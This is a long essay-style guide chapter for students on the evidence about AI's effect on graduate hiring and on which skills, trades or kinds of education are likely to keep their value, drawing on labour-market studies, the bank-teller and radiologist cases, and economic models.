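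Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates shrank the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9, which is hard to distinguish statistically from zero. If the pandemic left graduates worse prepared, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But if AI replaces what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Among occupations in which few workers have degrees, employment of young people also fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which favours the AI explanation.

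The gap is also much smaller in national data. It was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, compared with 13.2 in the ADP records. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, which has few very small firms. If so, a student who can't find an analyst's job at a bank might still find one elsewhere.

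### No jump in graduate unemployment

Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to compare June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. The season matters because unemployment in this group runs nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when a new class starts looking for work. They thought 2026 might be the first year workplaces used AI widely enough for its effects on graduates to show.

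Fairlie and Wu found that graduate unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or significantly faster than unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. They also counted the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. Including this group raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

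This is compatible with a 19% gap because Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted jobs in particular occupations at a fixed set of firms, while Fairlie and Wu counted people across the country who had no job and wanted one. In the table above, 63 exposed jobs disappear and 43 others appear. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer in 2022 but now works as a stock clerk lowers the first count and leaves the second unchanged. If she goes back to university instead, she drops out of Fairlie and Wu's sample.

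The comparisons differ too. If the trouble began around 2024 and grew slowly, Fairlie and Wu's baseline summers already include some of it. Comparing graduates with young people who have no degree can hide an effect on both groups, and customer service, an exposed occupation, employs many people without degrees. The survey is also small, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, they found the results very noisy for narrow groups of age and occupation.

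Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden wave of graduate unemployment. It is reassuring about whether a student will find a job, but much less so about whether it will be the job she trained for.

### Interest rates, remote work or AI

Economists disagree about how much of the trouble AI has caused. In *Looking for the Ladder* (January 2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the early decline came too soon for AI to have caused it. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument relies mostly on dates that anyone can check. Nearly half of the drop among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI began selling companies a version of ChatGPT with privacy and security assurances only that August, and in late 2023 fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI within six months. Job advertisements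 for the most exposed occupations had peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve started its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years.

They also explained why a general hiring freeze could look as if it targeted young workers. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms hired nobody and laid nobody off for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Every older group would also lose its oldest members, but would gain the same number from the group below. Payroll records would therefore show a sharp fall only among the young, even though firms had treated every age alike.

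*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replied in February that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive and hardly exposed. This only partly answers the objection, because the paper's measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could easily miss how higher borrowing costs affected software firms in 2022. A better answer is that the gap kept widening until the middle of 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The ageing effect also doesn't easily explain why the August revision found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations take on newcomers at more similar rates.

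When the Stanford team allowed for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024, and the team accepted that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. AI is a more believable cause of a decline that began in 2024, because firms could buy the tools by then. But in August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that these estimates had become more sensitive to the choice of method, so the 2024 date is less certain than it looked in February.

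Remote work may also have made it harder for graduates to find first jobs. According to The Daily Upside, researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among graduates under 29 to remote work. One of them, Natalia Emanuel, argued in a post quoted by CBS News that employers hesitate to put new graduates on scattered teams because it is harder to teach them remotely. The rise was only 0.6 percentage points, from 3.1% just before the pandemic to 3.7% in the years after it, so remote work would account for about 0.4 points. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people can do an occupation's work remotely. In the payroll data, though, allowing for remote work shrinks the gap only from 18 points to 15. Many office jobs suit both remote work and AI, so the two causes are hard to separate and may well be acting together.

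In *Class of 2026* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, blames low hiring in general, with employers in all kinds of industries taking on fewer people. It also reports that the information sector, which many people expect AI to hit early, employs only 2.3% of young graduates, which is a good reason not to generalise from stories about technology companies. However, banks, hospitals and shops also employ programmers and customer service staff, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap in the payroll data when they leave technology firms out.

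Some evidence links AI adoption to more hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cited a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level employment grew 12% in the two years after adoption. But firms that are growing anyway can afford more software, and they may be taking business from competitors that hire less. An earlier Danish study by Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard is more convincing. As Iscenko and Curto Millet recount, it found that AI had practically no effect on earnings or hours, and that a decline in early-career employment in Denmark had other causes.

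AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations since about 2024, most of all where people use it to do whole tasks. It probably did not cause most of the decline in the graduate job market since 2019, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it contributed.

### What a student can infer

A student who graduates next summer faces the same shortage of openings whatever caused it. The cause matters more to someone with several years of study left, because a hiring slump usually ends, but AI is likely to keep improving.

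For now, the main risk in an exposed occupation is not getting hired in the first place. People who already work in one have not lost their jobs at an unusual rate, and their older colleagues have done well. That is some reason to take a decent first job when one is offered, since the same offer may be harder to get two years later. But ten years of experience may not protect today's entrants as it protects a 35-year-old now, who learned the trade before AI could do the junior work. Nobody has yet seen how careers that begin now will turn out.

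Headcounts also fall more slowly than openings for new applicants. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 each year and all of them stay, so it has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If it then hires 90, 80 and 70 in three successive years, the group shrinks to 340. The headcount is down 15%, but someone applying in the third year finds 30% fewer openings. In reality, some people join at 24 or leave after a year, but the published gap could still understate how much harder it has become to get a first job.

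These figures are weak evidence about first jobs in 2030. The main payroll results stop in June 2026, and many of the people on those payrolls were hired when AI was much weaker. The best models can now often finish much longer software tasks than they could in January. Even a perfect measurement of AI's effect up to June would only cover what firms did with older products.

The effect on jobs may not grow in proportion to AI's ability. If AI can do 80% of a junior analyst's work, the firm still needs somebody for the rest, and might even hire more analysts because each one now gets more done. If AI can do all of it, that reason for hiring disappears. Employment could therefore look healthy until shortly before it falls. Small effects in 2026 are consistent both with AI transforming work by 2030 and with it taking decades, and most forecasters predicted them. They should therefore hardly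 change a student's view of which timeline is right.

The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast, and there is no good reason to expect the gap to keep widening at the same rate. If it did widen by four points a year, it would reach about 35% in the summer of 2030, when someone who started college this autumn would graduate. Two changes would be more worrying than the gap growing by another point or two. One is young people in exposed jobs losing them at a higher rate, which would mean that getting hired no longer offers much security. The other is a similar gap among workers in their thirties, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab already sees faint signs of one up to the age of 34.

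## Judging which skills will gain or lose value

Payroll records let researchers compare whole occupations, but students learn skills, and AI can make one part of a job almost worthless while making another more valuable. Todd therefore prefers to ask which skills will gain value rather than which job titles will survive. His advice starts from a pattern in past automation, in which machines take over part of a job and the number of people doing that job goes up.

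### Bank tellers

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at a teller's window, so banks had good reason to replace their tellers. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, found that the average urban branch had 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while 80,000 Hours gives the fall as 21 to 13. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose 43%. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time on work a cash machine could not do, such as getting to know customers and selling them financial services.

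These numbers alone don't explain why tellers kept their jobs. If a bank needs 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, it must open 54% more branches to employ as many people. The 43% increase in urban branches therefore leaves about 7% fewer urban tellers. Total teller employment still rose, so the urban figures must miss some of the growth. Oks also quotes the economist David Autor, who partly credits deregulation for the new branches.

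The same arithmetic works for any job. If machines take over a share s of the labour in each unit of output, employment holds steady only if output grows to

1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. If machines do half the work, output has to double. Power looms took over 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, according to Bessen, so output had to grow fiftyfold. Cloth became so cheap that the number of factory weavers increased anyway. When machines do all the work, no growth in output is enough.

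Teller employment fell once customers could bank on their phones. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022. The Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, reports that bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and have since fallen by roughly 20,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which doesn't limit its count to full-time jobs, found 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and expects 13% fewer by 2035. The decline has affected newcomers most. *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, from the Burning Glass Institute, reports that employment fell nearly 30% after 2010, while job advertisements fell by almost two thirds.

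Oks points out that cash machines took over tasks inside the branch, whereas phones removed the reason to visit it. Talking to customers had looked like the safe part of a teller's job, but it shrank because customers stopped coming in. A student who picks a skill only because AI can't do it could also find that demand for it shrinks.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. But the number of American radiologists rose from 29,530 in 2021 to 31,960 in 2023, according to 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* Radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

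The chapter explains this with a study of 14 radiologists in Vancouver. They spent 36% of their time interpreting images and 44% on other work, such as supervising scans, performing procedures, advising doctors and caring for patients. If AI halved the time they spent on images, each could handle about 22% more cases. Even if AI read every image instantly and nobody had to check its readings, the increase would be only 57%. Hospitals that want more scans can easily use that extra capacity without dismissing anyone.

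The study is small and dates from 2013, and AI may also learn some of radiologists' other work, so the study is better evidence that Hinton misjudged what radiologists do all day than that radiology is a safe career. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. They operate the scanners, so the shortage suggests strong demand for scans and people to perform them, but not necessarily for people to read them.

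### When AI can do almost everything

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Epoch AI is a research group that studies AI progress and its economic effects. In its model, investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The effect on wages depends mostly on how the tasks fit together. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), combines the work done on every task i into a total

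T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

A negative ρ means doing a lot of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. AI and people are interchangeable on tasks AI can do, and only people can do the rest.

Suppose AI can do a share f of all tasks, and does them in unlimited quantity. All L workers move to the remaining tasks. Taking ρ = −1 for simplicity, the total becomes

T = L / (1 − f)²

With half of tasks automated, the economy gets four times as much work done as it would without AI. With 90% automated, it gets a hundred times as much done, and with 99%, ten thousand times. Human labour is then the only thing in short supply, so each worker is extremely valuable. The formula no longer applies at 100%, because an extra person adds no more than an extra copy of the AI, and her wage can fall to what that copy costs to run.

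80,000 Hours describes a run of the model in which AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s. Wages rise about tenfold until around 2037 and then crash to zero. If people remain necessary for 1% of tasks, wages never crash, and Todd says they keep rising indefinitely.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. GATE has no labour market, and *GATE* lists wages among the things the model can't yet represent. The wage curve shows how much one more worker would add to output, which equals her wage only if employers compete for her. In the model, people whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good. There is no retraining, job search or new kind of task. The model also doesn't separate physical work from mental work, and Epoch AI concedes that software would in practice need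 robots to replace all labour.

The model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, so it can't be used to judge whether that will happen. Under the default settings, 20% of world output goes to AI immediately, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI says the results are not its forecasts and the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern.

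The 1% result is especially unreliable for any one person, because it assumes that displaced workers can learn whatever tasks make up the last 1%. Wages could also collapse earlier if AI displaced people faster than the remaining tasks could absorb them. Some people would then have to compete with AI on tasks it can already do, and would earn only what the AI costs to run.

The scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also support the general pattern. Wages stay flat or rise, depending on the industry, as long as AI raises economic growth to no more than about twice its normal rate. Workers do badly in some of the scenarios where growth is faster than anything in history. It is therefore reasonable to plan for a period when the work AI can't do pays well, but nobody knows how long that period will last.

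### Todd's four tests

In his June 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd proposed four tests for whether AI will make a skill more valuable.

Todd first asks whether the skill is hard for AI. Economists would call this low substitution, since employers can't easily use AI instead of a person. He expects AI to struggle where it has little data to learn from, as with physical movement. He also expects it to struggle with tasks that are messy or take years to show results, and starting a company is an example of both. A skill may also be protected because people insist on a human. The law may require a person to take responsibility, or a profession may control who can practise. Personal preference is weaker protection. Todd observes that most couples would rather have live musicians at their wedding but usually play a recording because it is much cheaper.

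Another test is whether people need the skill to put AI to use. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that more of one thing makes another more valuable. Todd contrasts choosing which scientific problems AI should work on with making bespoke suits in Naples. AI can't easily replace the tailor, but better AI doesn't create more work for him either.

A skill's value also depends on whether people would buy far more of the product if it became cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If automation cuts the labour needed per unit and the price by the same small percentage, employment grows only when the elasticity is above 1. Todd files one tax return a year and wouldn't file two if they were half the price. But people took many more taxi rides once apps made them cheap and convenient.

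Finally, the skill should be hard for other people to learn, so that higher pay doesn't quickly attract more workers. Economists call this inelastic labour supply. Waiting tables at an expensive restaurant is hard to automate, but plenty of people could learn it, which limits how far pay can rise. Wiring a data centre takes much longer to learn. Technology can remove this protection. London taxi drivers used to have to memorise the city's streets, and Todd told 80,000 Hours that ride apps cut drivers' pay by about 20% and tripled their number.

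The later guide chapter recommends skills that pass at least two of the tests, are already valuable and don't take too long to learn for what they pay. Passing two may not be enough if a skill fails the first test. Strong demand for a product, for instance, helps workers only while making it still requires them. Proving theorems is hard to learn, and science could use many more proofs, but neither will keep mathematicians employed if AI proves theorems better and more cheaply.

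### The 2025 recommendations in December 2026

Todd used the tests to choose six groups of skills:

- using AI to solve real problems
- personal effectiveness, including social skills and the ability to learn quickly
- leadership, including management, strategy and deep expertise
- communications and taste
- getting things done in government
- complex physical work, such as surgery or data-centre construction

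He was less certain about coding, applied maths and science, and about routine office work such as administration, translation and standard analysis. He also had doubts about visual creation and predictable manual jobs such as driving.

Some of his premises are now out of date. He wrote that AI had automated so little partly because it could do only about one-hour tasks in software engineering, its strongest field. The best models can now do tasks that take a day or more. He also thought AI was still not great at new conceptual insights, but it has since proved major theorems.

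Todd treated messy tasks and long tasks as hard for roughly the same reason, but progress in 2026 suggests that they are quite different. A computer can check every step of even a very long proof, but nobody can check a company's strategy that way. The length of its tasks now protects a skill's value much less than it did in 2025, while the lack of a clear right answer still seems to help.

This weakens the case for deep expertise more than the case for management. Todd expected research taste and conceptual insight to be among the last things AI would master, but he warned that the standard for being an expert would keep rising, and in mathematics it has risen enormously. A student who needs eight years to become an expert has to guess what will be left for experts to do in 2034. The case for management has held up better because much of the work is deciding what to do, settling disagreements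 and taking responsibility.

Using AI for real work is still good advice, and 80,000 Hours later called this its top recommendation. But part of the skill is working around each model's weaknesses, and that knowledge goes out of date with the next model. The skill is also fairly easy to learn, so on its own it does badly on Todd's fourth test. It is worth more to someone who also knows a field such as hospital care or building regulation.

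Personal effectiveness keeps its value because it is useful in almost every job. Social skills may matter more if small teams direct a lot of AI and have to coordinate closely, although a skill can be useful everywhere without being scarce. The recommendation to work in government is one of those that depend least on what AI can do, since citizens may want people to make decisions even when AI would make better ones. That protects senior decision-makers more than the junior staff who write their briefings, and Todd expected the number of junior posts to fall. Communications has a similar weakness, because readers may stay loyal to a person they trust, but only so many people can have a large audience.

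Physical skills have held their value so far, though robots are improving. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, from November 2026, Google DeepMind reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. This is the kind of predictable work Todd was already worried about. The result is much weaker evidence about whether robots could do the work of a plumber who has to find a leak behind a bathroom wall.

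Manufacturing will also take time. Todd put robot production in the millions and thought it would take about a billion robots to do all manual jobs. If factories made five million suitable robots a year and doubled their output annually, they would need almost eight years to build that many. But buyers will probably put the first robots where labour is most expensive, so workers in a well-paid trade could face competition long before there are a billion robots. 80,000 Hours has become a little less enthusiastic about complex physical skills. In 2025 it listed them among the skills most likely to gain value, but in the guide chapter it expects their value to grow with the economy, not obviously faster.

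The skills on Todd's uncertain list now look less likely to keep their value than they did. Coding to a clear specification is the most obvious example, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Translation and standard analysis are also vulnerable because AI has many examples to learn from and the tasks are fairly short and clear.

### Software, nursing and managing AI agents

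The tests are easier to apply if you break a job into tasks. A researcher at Epoch AI picked several tasks from his own work, including rebuilding the web interface for GATE, and estimated when AI would do each one well enough that he would want to use the result. He didn't treat those dates as predictions of when he would lose his job.

| Test | Writing software | Nursing | Managing AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
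| Hard for AI? | Mostly no | Yes for hands-on care, less so for records and monitoring | Partly, and probably less each year |
| Needed to use AI? | Yes for specifying and reviewing, less for typing code | Mostly no | Yes |
| Would people want far more? | Probably | Yes, but public budgets may limit jobs and pay | Depends on what the agents produce |
| Hard for others to learn? | Less than it was | Yes, unless AI shortens the training | The tools no, good judgement yes |

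Software shows why we have to judge individual skills. In May, Todd told 80,000 Hours that engineers had in effect each become managers of ten AI agents, and felt busier than before because they couldn't review the code fast enough. Reviewing had become the bottleneck, much as selling did in the bank branch. But AI may learn to review code too, since a computer can run many of the tests. In 2025 Todd thought that spending a month or two learning to code might have become more valuable, even if spending years on it had become less so. That still seems right, because a few months may be enough to build something useful with AI and notice some of its mistakes, whereas years spent practising routine programming are a bad bet.

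Nursing is a better choice for someone who mainly wants a livelihood. It involves physical work in unpredictable situations, and patients often want a person there. People also tend to spend more on healthcare as they get richer, but pay is less certain. 80,000 Hours notes that healthcare salaries in the UK fell in real terms over the previous decade. AI could make nurses more valuable by letting them do work that now needs a doctor, or it could hold their wages down by making nursing easier to enter. Todd suggests that the number of nurses might grow, but more jobs don't necessarily mean better pay, as the taxi drivers found.

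Managing AI agents probably has the largest short-term upside and the least certain future. Someone who directs them well gets far more done, which is valuable in a small AI safety team as well as in business. According to Todd, there is already evidence that good managers of people are better at managing AI teams. But the teller arithmetic also applies to managers. If one person can supervise 100 agents instead of 10, employers need 90% fewer managers unless they want ten times as much work done. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher.

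A manager of AI agents also has to know when the agents are wrong. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) argues that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. That is a good reason to learn to read scans, balance accounts or write some code, even if AI will later do most of it. But junior jobs have traditionally provided much of the practice, and firms are hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI. Todd suggests that students look for small, growing organisations, where newcomers get responsibility sooner, or practise on side projects.

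### A trade or an office job

Even if physical skills are among the most durable, Todd objects to a student swapping consulting for plumbing, because today's pay gap matters as well as the direction of wages. He would rather the student look for office work that is harder for AI to do, such as a job that involves managing people or a lot of contact with clients.

An invented example shows how long catching up can take. Suppose an office job pays $100,000 and a trade pays $60,000. Pay in the trade then rises 5% a year after inflation, while office pay falls 2% a year. If R is the ratio of office pay to trade pay today, and g and h are the yearly growth rates in the trade and the office, annual pay becomes equal after

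ln(R) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

years, which here is about 7.4. The tradesperson's total earnings don't catch up until the sixteenth year. With a short planning horizon, the office job therefore looks better even though its pay is falling every year.

But the example assumes that the student gets the office job. Suppose she has only a 60% chance of getting it and would otherwise earn $40,000. Her expected starting pay drops to $76,000, so annual pay on the two paths becomes equal in less than three and a half years, and total earnings become equal in the eighth year. Apprentices also usually earn a wage while college students pay fees, which makes both happen sooner. Since the main risk in AI-exposed occupations so far has been not getting hired, a student should compare the trade with the job she is likely to get, rather than the best job her degree could lead to.

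Not all office work pays well, either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2025 at $43,030 for tellers and $48,620 for all financial clerks, both below the $50,980 median for all occupations. Todd's pay gap is therefore a weak argument for choosing clerical work over a skilled trade, though it is a good argument against leaving consulting for plumbing.

Trades also differ from one another. Electricians' wages in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, are already 37% above the national average, according to 80,000 Hours. That premium will last only if construction continues and other people don't retrain quickly enough to bring wages down. If the building boom ends, an electrician can work on houses or hospitals instead, probably for less money.

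Todd thinks the case for a trade has become stronger for people who were already unsure about college. Someone who likes practical work has good reason to accept a paid apprenticeship if they would have to borrow heavily for an ordinary degree. But someone with an offer from a consulting firm would probably do better to accept it than to learn a trade, and to save part of the salary, since the pay advantage may not last.

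## General learning ability or a narrow specialism

A student who can't tell whether consultants, nurses or electricians will do best in 2034 may prefer not to bet on any of them. She could try to become good at learning in general, and choose a field once the picture is clearer. The argument for doing this has three premises:

- Nobody can say which specialism will keep its value.
- General skills are useful in more possible futures than any one specialism.
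- Someone who learns fast can move into whatever work becomes scarce.

80,000 Hours accepts much of this, and adds that learning fast makes a person's other skills worth more.

Nobody knows which specialisms will last, but students can still choose using rough odds. Routine translation, for example, looks like a worse choice than hands-on nursing on almost any forecast. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason not to rely entirely on one narrow skill, but a much weaker reason to avoid specialising at all. The rest of the argument depends on how quickly skills go out of date, how hard it is to move to another field, and whether people can learn to learn faster, all of which economists and psychologists have studied.

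### How quickly technical skills date

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compares nearly 23 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. It counts a skill as new if at least 1,000 advertisements listed it in 2019 and it was absent, or 20 times rarer, in 2007. When it compares advertisements from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, about 29% of those from 2019 listed at least one new skill. The share was 47% for computing and mathematical jobs, but under 20% in education, law and social services. About 16% of the computing and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

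Experienced people in technical jobs also had to learn new skills. About 41% of advertisements for computing and engineering jobs listed new skills, whether the job was entry-level or required at least 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for entry-level jobs to 24% for jobs requiring four or more years' experience.

Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than graduates in most other subjects early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. For business graduates, the advantage fell from about 38% to 20%. Graduates in the natural and social sciences started out earning less and gained ground, although for natural scientists this was partly because so many went to graduate school.

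The decline comes from the jobs rather than the degrees. People with other degrees who took computing or engineering jobs started about 40% ahead, but their lead fell to 20% within a decade. Computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other fields saw their advantage grow. Many moved into management, and the share in technical jobs fell from 59% at age 26 to 41% at 50. A technical degree therefore seems to give people something they can use in other fields, though the advantage may partly exist because able students choose these subjects.

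Deming and Noray explain the pattern with a simple model in which learning competes with obsolescence. A worker's earnings in year t of a career are

w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is the career's pay level, H is what a worker learned in school, a is what she learns each year at work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose H = 100, a = 5 and w = 1. After ten years she earns 123 if 2% of tasks change each year, but 90 if 5% do. If she learned twice as fast at work (a = 10), she would earn 163 at the 2% rate and 120 at the 5% rate.

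So learning faster is worth 41 in the slow career and 30 in the fast one, because what she learns lasts longer in the slow one. Under this model, it could be poor advice to tell fast learners, as people often do, to go wherever things change most. The data fit the model fairly well. At age 24, people who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but by 40 they were no more likely to.

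None of this is a reason to avoid technical subjects, since their graduates were still a third ahead at 50. Deming and Noray also cite a study of Adobe Flash, a once common tool for web animation. After Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash, demand for Flash skills collapsed quickly, but the programmers' wages did not suffer because they picked up other technical skills. However, those programmers could move to related skills that were still in demand. If AI learns to write good code in every language at once, learning another language won't protect a programmer.

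### General and vocational schooling over a working life

Many European countries train a large share of teenagers for particular occupations, which allows a rough test of whether general skills last longer. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) used a survey from the 1990s to compare men of different ages in 11 such countries. At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with vocational training. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points with every ten years of age and closed at about 49, after which the generally educated men were more likely to have a job. Allowing for differences in literacy moved the crossover to 54.

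The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where apprenticeships are common. It did not appear in a group made up of the United States, Chile, Italy and New Zealand, so the same numbers probably don't apply to an American choosing between two college courses.

Older vocational workers might leave their jobs because the work is too physically demanding, rather than because their skills are outdated. To check this, Hanushek and colleagues used German data on more than 118,000 men and left out every occupation in which most workers often stand. The employment rate of generally educated men still started 13.6 percentage points below that of vocationally educated men, drew level at age 43 and was 11.5 points higher at 65. In Austria, they looked at men who lost their jobs when a plant closed. Blue-collar workers under 50 were more successful at finding new work than white-collar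 workers, but those over 50 were less successful. Blue-collar status is only a rough stand-in for vocational training, but looking at plant closures at least excludes men who left their jobs simply because they wanted to retire.

These results support the idea that general education stays useful for longer, but they don't show that it makes people adaptable by itself. Some of the benefit may come from more chances to retrain. About 37% of the generally educated men had received career-related training in the previous year, compared with 30% of the others, and in the apprenticeship countries the difference grew with age.

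Faster technological change should make a general education more valuable, and Hanushek and colleagues suggest that this explains why its advantage over vocational training varies between countries. Over a lifetime, general education was worth 24% more than vocational training in Germany and 6% more in Denmark, but 8% less in Switzerland, where the economy had grown about half as fast. On this reasoning, AI strengthens the case for a general education.

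But AI may also shorten careers, and vocational training pays off early. The lifetime figures count money received later as worth 3% less for each year of waiting. The two kinds of education come out equal if that rate rises to 9.6% in Germany, 5.4% in Denmark, or falls to 1% in Switzerland. A student can turn these rates into a question about AI. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that AI wipes out the earnings from either path for good. With an ordinary interest rate r, she should then discount future pay at

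(1 + r) / (1 − h) − 1

With r at 3%, general education loses its advantage once h reaches about 2.3% in Denmark and about 6% in Germany. At a steady 6% a year, AI would probably arrive within about eleven years. Ord's median forecast was 2038, twelve years away, which makes the two paths roughly equal for a German 16-year-old. On much shorter timelines, the apprenticeship is the better choice.

The calculation assumes that both paths end on the same day. If AI takes over office work several years before it can do manual trades, the apprenticeship does better still. If it changes the trades without replacing the people in them, general education recovers some of its advantage. Short timelines make the future harder to predict, but that alone doesn't mean they favour general education.

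### What it costs to specialise early

England and Scotland offer a closer comparison for someone going to university. English students normally apply to study one subject and then study little else. Scottish students traditionally enter a broad faculty, take several subjects for two years and then specialise. Each course teaches them about the subject and helps them judge whether it suits them. Students who specialise later know more about what suits them but have less time to study their chosen subject in depth.

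*Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) used this difference to test which matters more. English graduates were more likely than Scottish ones to take a job unrelated to their degree, even though they had more specialised skills to lose. If those skills mattered more than finding the right field, English graduates should have switched less. Welsh students, who specialise as early as English ones, switched about as often as they did. Malamud concluded that finding the right field was worth more than the extra specialised knowledge.

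Choosing the wrong field also had little lasting effect on pay. In *Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010), people who graduated in 1980 and took a job unrelated to their degree earned about 7% less in their first year than those who stayed in their field, but the difference had gone six years later. Average pay did not differ significantly between English and Scottish graduates at either point. In that survey, the difference between English and Scottish graduates in how often they switched fields stopped being statistically significant once Malamud allowed for where people worked, so the evidence that people who choose their field later find a better match is decent but not overwhelming.

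Six years of catching up hardly matters in a forty-year career, but it could use up most of the time available to someone planning for the medium scenario, in which automated AI research arrives in the early 2030s. A more basic difference is that the graduates of 1980 moved into occupations that were hiring, whereas someone who leaves a field because of AI may find that the neighbouring fields are shrinking too.

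More recent evidence from Singapore favours breadth. In 2007 the National University of Singapore's arts and social sciences faculty began requiring honours students to take more courses in their main subject. Seah, Pan and Tan (2025), in *Depth or Diversity?*, compared these students with earlier ones and with students in four faculties that had not required more specialisation. The change reduced the breadth of their courses by about 10%. Two years after graduating, they earned 1.9% less than they otherwise would have, which could easily be chance. By the sixth year the gap was 4.8%, which was only borderline significant.

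The more specialised graduates changed jobs about as often as the others, but their pay grew more slowly within firms. This doesn't fit the usual explanation for why breadth raises pay. Breadth may have made the other graduates better at the jobs they had. Pay for arts graduates may also have already been falling behind pay for engineers and computing graduates. Seah and colleagues had little chance to check this, because they had earnings data on only two intakes before the reform.

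### Whether people can learn to learn faster

Psychologists call it transfer when learning one task helps someone with another. Near transfer is between similar tasks, as when algebra helps someone with geometry, and far transfer is between tasks that are only loosely related, as when algebra helps someone learn Chinese. If a student could train a general ability to learn, for example by playing chess or doing memory exercises, that would be far transfer.

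Psychologists have doubted for more than a century that training one mental skill does much to improve others. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. The two researchers concluded that improving one mental skill rarely improves another by as much, however similar the skills are.

Modern research mostly supports them. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) describes an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering almost 22,000 people who had trained with memory tasks, video games, music, chess or exercise games. Far transfer initially showed a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations. This fell to zero after the analysis corrected for unpublished failures and kept only studies in which the comparison group also did a demanding activity. Near transfer remained after similar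 checks.

Only three of the samples behind the corrected figure came from chess, so there is little evidence about chess alone. The programmes were also fairly short, and three years of studying physics might have an effect that a few weeks of memory games can't. Still, anyone who sells a course in general learning ability should have to show that it works, and Gobet and Sala found no programme that worked.

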